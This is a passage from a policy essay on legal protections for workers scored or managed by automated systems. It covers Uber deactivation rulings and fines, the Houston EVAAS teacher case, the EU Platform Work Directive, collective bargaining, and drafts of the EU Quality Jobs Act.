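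The ruling gave the drivers a right to information about the decisions. Later, in August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after a separate complaint by 171 French drivers through the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The fine was for automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for failing to inform drivers about them properly. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* states that Uber's system automatically suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The decisions based on ratings are the most relevant to automated feedback, because a customer's rating assesses someone's work.

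Uber has appealed. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that, according to the company, suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and permanent deactivations were never automated. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because low ratings had led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes the fraud suspensions, so it understates how many people the systems affected. The size of the fine also depends more on Uber's turnover than on the number of drivers affected. The maximum is 4% of worldwide turnover, or about €1.78 billion on a turnover of €44.5 billion, and the authority imposed 46% of the maximum.

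In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also make clear that an employer or bank could call such a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would weaken one of a worker's best arguments, which is that her manager could have made the decision.

Britain has no general AI law and leaves AI to existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner for data and the equality watchdog for discrimination. It has already loosened its version of the European rule on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force on this point since February 2026, employers can generally make significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the worker, let her respond and give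 her access to a human who can reconsider. A British worker can therefore lose her job before any human reviews the decision, whereas the European rule at least starts from a presumption against decisions made by software alone.

California's privacy regulator has tried to define real human review. Its rules took effect in January 2026, with compliance due a year later. A business is exempt from the duties for automated decisions only if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. This definition is closer to the previous section's conditions for real review than anything in the text of the GDPR.

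None of these rules entitles an adviser to human review of a score of 78 that leads only to a coaching session. Mostly that is sensible, since nobody could review every comment about filler words. But scores can also harm an adviser through several small decisions, none of which a court would call significant, such as slightly worse shifts, a slightly smaller bonus and a slightly weaker reference. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a Dutch collective action, raises part of this problem. The claimants argue that every automated fare and ride allocation breaks Article 22. If they win, Article 22 will cover many more everyday management decisions than it does now.

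### Reasons and appeal

An adviser in the EU can ask for a copy of her personal data even when no decision has followed from it. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that this data can include an examiner's comments, in a case brought by Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The court held that both his answers and the comments on them were his personal data. An AI's comments on an adviser's call are surely her data too. She can therefore see what the system wrote, but she will struggle to use data protection law to change the mark, because the right to correct inaccurate data works well for factual errors, such as a misheard fee, but badly for opinions about her empathy.

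If a solely automated decision seriously affects her, she can also demand meaningful information about its logic. Employers' usual objection is that the logic is a trade secret, and a case about teachers in Houston shows how far employers can take that objection.

The Houston school district used a program called EVAAS, from the software company SAS, to measure how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results. The real model is complicated, but the idea behind it is simple. If a teacher has $n$ pupils, $y_i$ is pupil $i$'s result and $\hat{y}_i$ is the result that the model expected, the teacher's score is roughly

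$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)$$

A teacher whose pupils did four points better than expected on average would get a score of 4. The score depends on the expected results, which the program calculated from the test records of many other pupils. SAS kept its equations and code secret, even from the district. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores that neither they nor their employer could check.

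Several teachers and their union sued. Their expert testified that nobody could verify a score without the company's equations, code and assumptions, and the district did not rebut this. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score. Each expected result depended on other pupils' data, so a correction meant rerunning the analysis for everybody, which cost money and could change every other teacher's score.

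In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, rejected most of the teachers' claims. He found that the scores might be imprecise but that using them was not irrational enough to be unconstitutional. He let one claim go to trial, on procedural due process, the constitutional rule that the government must give people a fair procedure before it takes away something like a secure job. Teachers who couldn't check a score had no real chance to show it was wrong. He didn't order SAS to reveal anything, because he thought the proper remedy was for the district to stop using secret scores for such decisions. The two sides settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify and paid $237,000 in legal fees.

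The case is a clear but narrow victory for contestability. The constitutional rule binds only public employers, and it protected the teachers' interest in keeping their jobs, not in their scores. If the district had used the same secret scores only to assign extra training, the teachers would have had no claim. Most private employees in the United States can be fired without any reason, so a wrong score gives them no claim unless it involves something else illegal, such as discrimination.

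The Amsterdam court rejected the trade-secret argument more directly. Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, said that explaining how they detect fraud would reveal secrets and help people evade the checks. According to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, the court found that withholding the information was disproportionate, given the effect of unexplained dismissals on workers. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union, describes an order covering the factors behind a decision and their weighting at an aggregate level. Uber did not have to publish its code.

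In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled similarly in a case about an Austrian credit check. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form she can understand. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

Employers have a sound argument for keeping fraud checks secret, because a driver who knows which detour triggers an alert can stay just below the limit. The argument is much weaker for feedback. A firm that wants advisers to explain the fee early has good reason to tell them that the system checks for it. If staff can raise their scores without improving their work once they know the criteria, the criteria are bad, and keeping them secret only hides the problem. Vendors can protect their code and still let employers show workers the criterion,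 its weight and the passage that led to the verdict.

Workers can win the right to an explanation in court and still struggle to get one. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling in the cases of two drivers, from Britain and Portugal. It ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day (Faragher, 2023, *Uber fined after 'robo-firing' drivers*). The French drivers complained to their regulator in 2020, and the fine for the automated decisions came in 2026. That is too slow for an adviser who loses her December bonus and needs an answer by January.

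The Platform Work Directive is better designed for this. A worker can ask for a human to review a decision that affects her, and the platform must reply within two weeks, with written reasons for serious decisions such as closing an account. American evidence suggests that quick appeals would matter to many people. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those, or about one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared, though people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

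Employers worry about the cost of appeals. If 200 advisers each disputed two scores a year and each dispute took half an hour, the total would be 200 hours, or about an eighth of one full-time job. Most call centres could afford this, but the cost would rise quickly if staff disputed every score that affected their bonus. However, that many disputes would also give the firm useful information about its scores.

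### Consultation and bargaining

Individual rights put the burden of contesting feedback on the person with the least information and often the most to lose. A new adviser who suspects that the software misinterprets her accent can't compare her scores with those of 50 colleagues, but a union or works council can.

Collective rights can also address a system before it has harmed anyone. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration panel decides. The rule applies whether the employer plans to coach people or dismiss them, so of all the existing protections, it probably covers informal feedback most reliably. But it helps only where employees have elected a council.

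The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, and to give workers a private channel for talking to each other. Simet and Bacciarelli connect this to how software can punish collective action without anyone intending it. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised riders, because its system cut their access to shifts if they had missed work, even when ill or on strike. The ruling also shows that discrimination law can apply to a score that never led to a formal decision.

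Consultation can achieve little if it comes late, as the British call-centre representatives complained. The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue instead for bargaining, which requires the workers' agreement. They point out that a system can satisfy every privacy rule and still set unreasonable targets. American unions make a similar case, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* calls for giving workers "countervailing power" as employers deploy AI. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so most of the others have nobody to bargain for them.

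Tsai's *AI-Powered Performance Feedback* sketches a possible collective agreement in which unions help design and oversee the system, explicit rules limit its use for discipline, and workers have a grievance procedure. Nobody has tested this scenario, but a rule against disciplinary use is much harder to drop quietly when it is in a collective agreement than when it is only a manager's promise.

Employers reply that bargaining delays useful tools and that software changes too often to negotiate each version. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, has argued that existing laws cover the risks. Employers are partly right about updates, since no firm can negotiate every bug fix. But an update can also change everyone's scores at once, as the essay-grading tests showed. An agreement could leave routine changes to the employer and require talks only when scores change by more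 than an agreed amount or when the firm wants to use the scores for a new purpose.

The best evidence that employers can consult workers without losing much productivity comes from an OECD experiment in three German firms. Aloisi and De Stefano report that consultation there preserved productivity gains and improved job quality. Three firms is a small sample, though, and German managers have decades of practice in dealing with works councils. A firm that had never consulted its workers might find the process slower and more contentious, at least at first.

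### The Quality Jobs Act

Most European employees are not app workers, so until the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, they depend largely on the GDPR and whatever protections their own country provides. Use of these tools is growing. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an EU survey from October 2026 in which 42% of small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies already used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses.

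The Commission's answer is the Quality Jobs Act. As of 9 December 2026, the Commission had not officially proposed it but was due to present it on 15 December. Information about its contents comes from leaked drafts, which the Commission can still change.

Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) describes a draft that would ban firing by algorithm, emotion tracking and the processing of brain data. Unions could request reviews of flawed systems, and workers could get compensation for harm. The draft also includes a right to disconnect from work.

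*Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one draft would let national governments allow exceptions to the ban on processing brain data for "specific and duly justified purposes", such as tracking fatigue in dangerous jobs. Journalists have seen several versions, and only some include the safety exemptions. The article also says member states would have to ensure, after consulting unions and employers' groups, that employers' use of algorithmic management is proportionate.

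For an adviser with a coaching score, the unions' right to request a review could matter more than the ban on automated firing, because unions may be able to use it before anyone loses a job. That will depend on how the final text defines a flawed system and whether a union can see enough of the scores to recognise one. Unions expect governments to weaken the plan. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) reports that Susanna Salovaara, who represents Finnish unions in Brussels, fears the political climate will weaken it.

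The Quality Jobs Act will also take time. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, the EU adopted it in 2024, and governments had until December 2026 to put it into national law, which most failed to do. If the Act took as long, its rules on algorithmic management would reach European workplaces at the end of 2031.
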